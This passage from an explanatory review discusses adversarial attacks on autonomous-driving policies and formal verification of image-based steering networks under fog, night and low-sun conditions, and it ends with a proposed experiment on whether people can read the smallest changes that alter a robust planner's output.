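where π(s) gives the probability of each action for an observation s, δ is the attacker's perturbation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In this formula, ε limits the change in behaviour, not the perturbation. The average covers only the moments when the attacker acts, since the attacker has a limited number of attempts and learns to save them for critical situations.

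*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that a locally smooth policy could still do badly against an adversary that coordinated its perturbations over many steps, so smoothness at each step doesn't rule out a crash.

### Guarantees for small steering networks

Adversarial training shows only that particular attacks failed. Verification instead computes a range that the output can't leave for any input in a given set. It passes the whole set through the network layer by layer, replacing each unit's response with simple upper and lower limits. Because these limits are approximate, the range may be wider than necessary.

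Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this to steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 units. They avoided the usual set, which contains every image within some pixel distance of the original, because a set large enough to include a night scene would also include images that no camera could produce. For each position on a simulated road, they took one clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended them:

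x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

This leaves the verifier with one unknown number per position instead of thousands of pixels. The team certified a network if the average change in steering over the whole route stayed within 0.84° for every way the strength s could vary along the road. At 20 miles per hour, a steady error of that size would take a centred car to the edge of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

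The certificates matched the closed-loop result in 10 of the 12 informative tests. Networks trained only on clear images failed in every condition except fog on the highway, while those trained on all the conditions stayed in their lane throughout. Both mismatches involved the network trained on all the conditions for the second road, an urban route. It drove safely in fog and at night but failed certification for both. It would exceed the limit only if the fog or darkness changed from one position to the next in the worst possible way.

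Two of the matches are less convincing than they look. On the second road, the steering error of the network trained on clear images exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths, about 41% for fog and 60% for low sun, and was within it at full strength. Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the car left its lane, but they drove it in the full-strength conditions, so a weakness at intermediate strengths can't explain those failures. The car may instead have made large steering errors at a few bends, which were hidden by averaging over the route.

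The blend could still produce a readable counterfactual. An engineer could lower s to find the thinnest fog that pushes the steering past the limit, then explain that the car would have stayed in its lane if the fog had been thinner. This explanation is readable because the engineer chose a readable kind of change in advance, so it can't reveal weaknesses to other kinds of change.

Other researchers also reduce the set of images before verifying a controller. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did so for a taxiing aircraft whose controller takes an image of only 128 values. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe street images with an eight-number code and cover changes in brightness and motion blur. Their guarantee applies to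 the images a generator draws from this code, and assumes that redrawing a photograph this way changes the controller's output by about 1% at most. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that such codes make the set of images needlessly large, and computes each image from the vehicle's physical state instead. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, use geometric changes to the image for a similar purpose.

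### The missing test on a driving policy

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ghalan's team measured whether people could read the smallest change that alters a robust policy's output. The direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from digits, everyday objects and tables of data. It may not carry over to UniAD, because the hypothesis assumes that a model has learned to ignore all the perturbations it trained against, and the retrained planner's error still rises by a third under attack.

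A suitable experiment would compare the original and retrained versions of the same planner. Researchers could take recorded scenes where both versions brake and, for each scene, search for the smallest L2 change that makes each version keep going. They could then show the changes to two groups of volunteers, one for each version, and ask them to predict what their version would do in new scenes, as in the OCTET study. Two more groups, shown only the planners' decisions, would help them check whether the retrained planner was easier to predict even without the changes.
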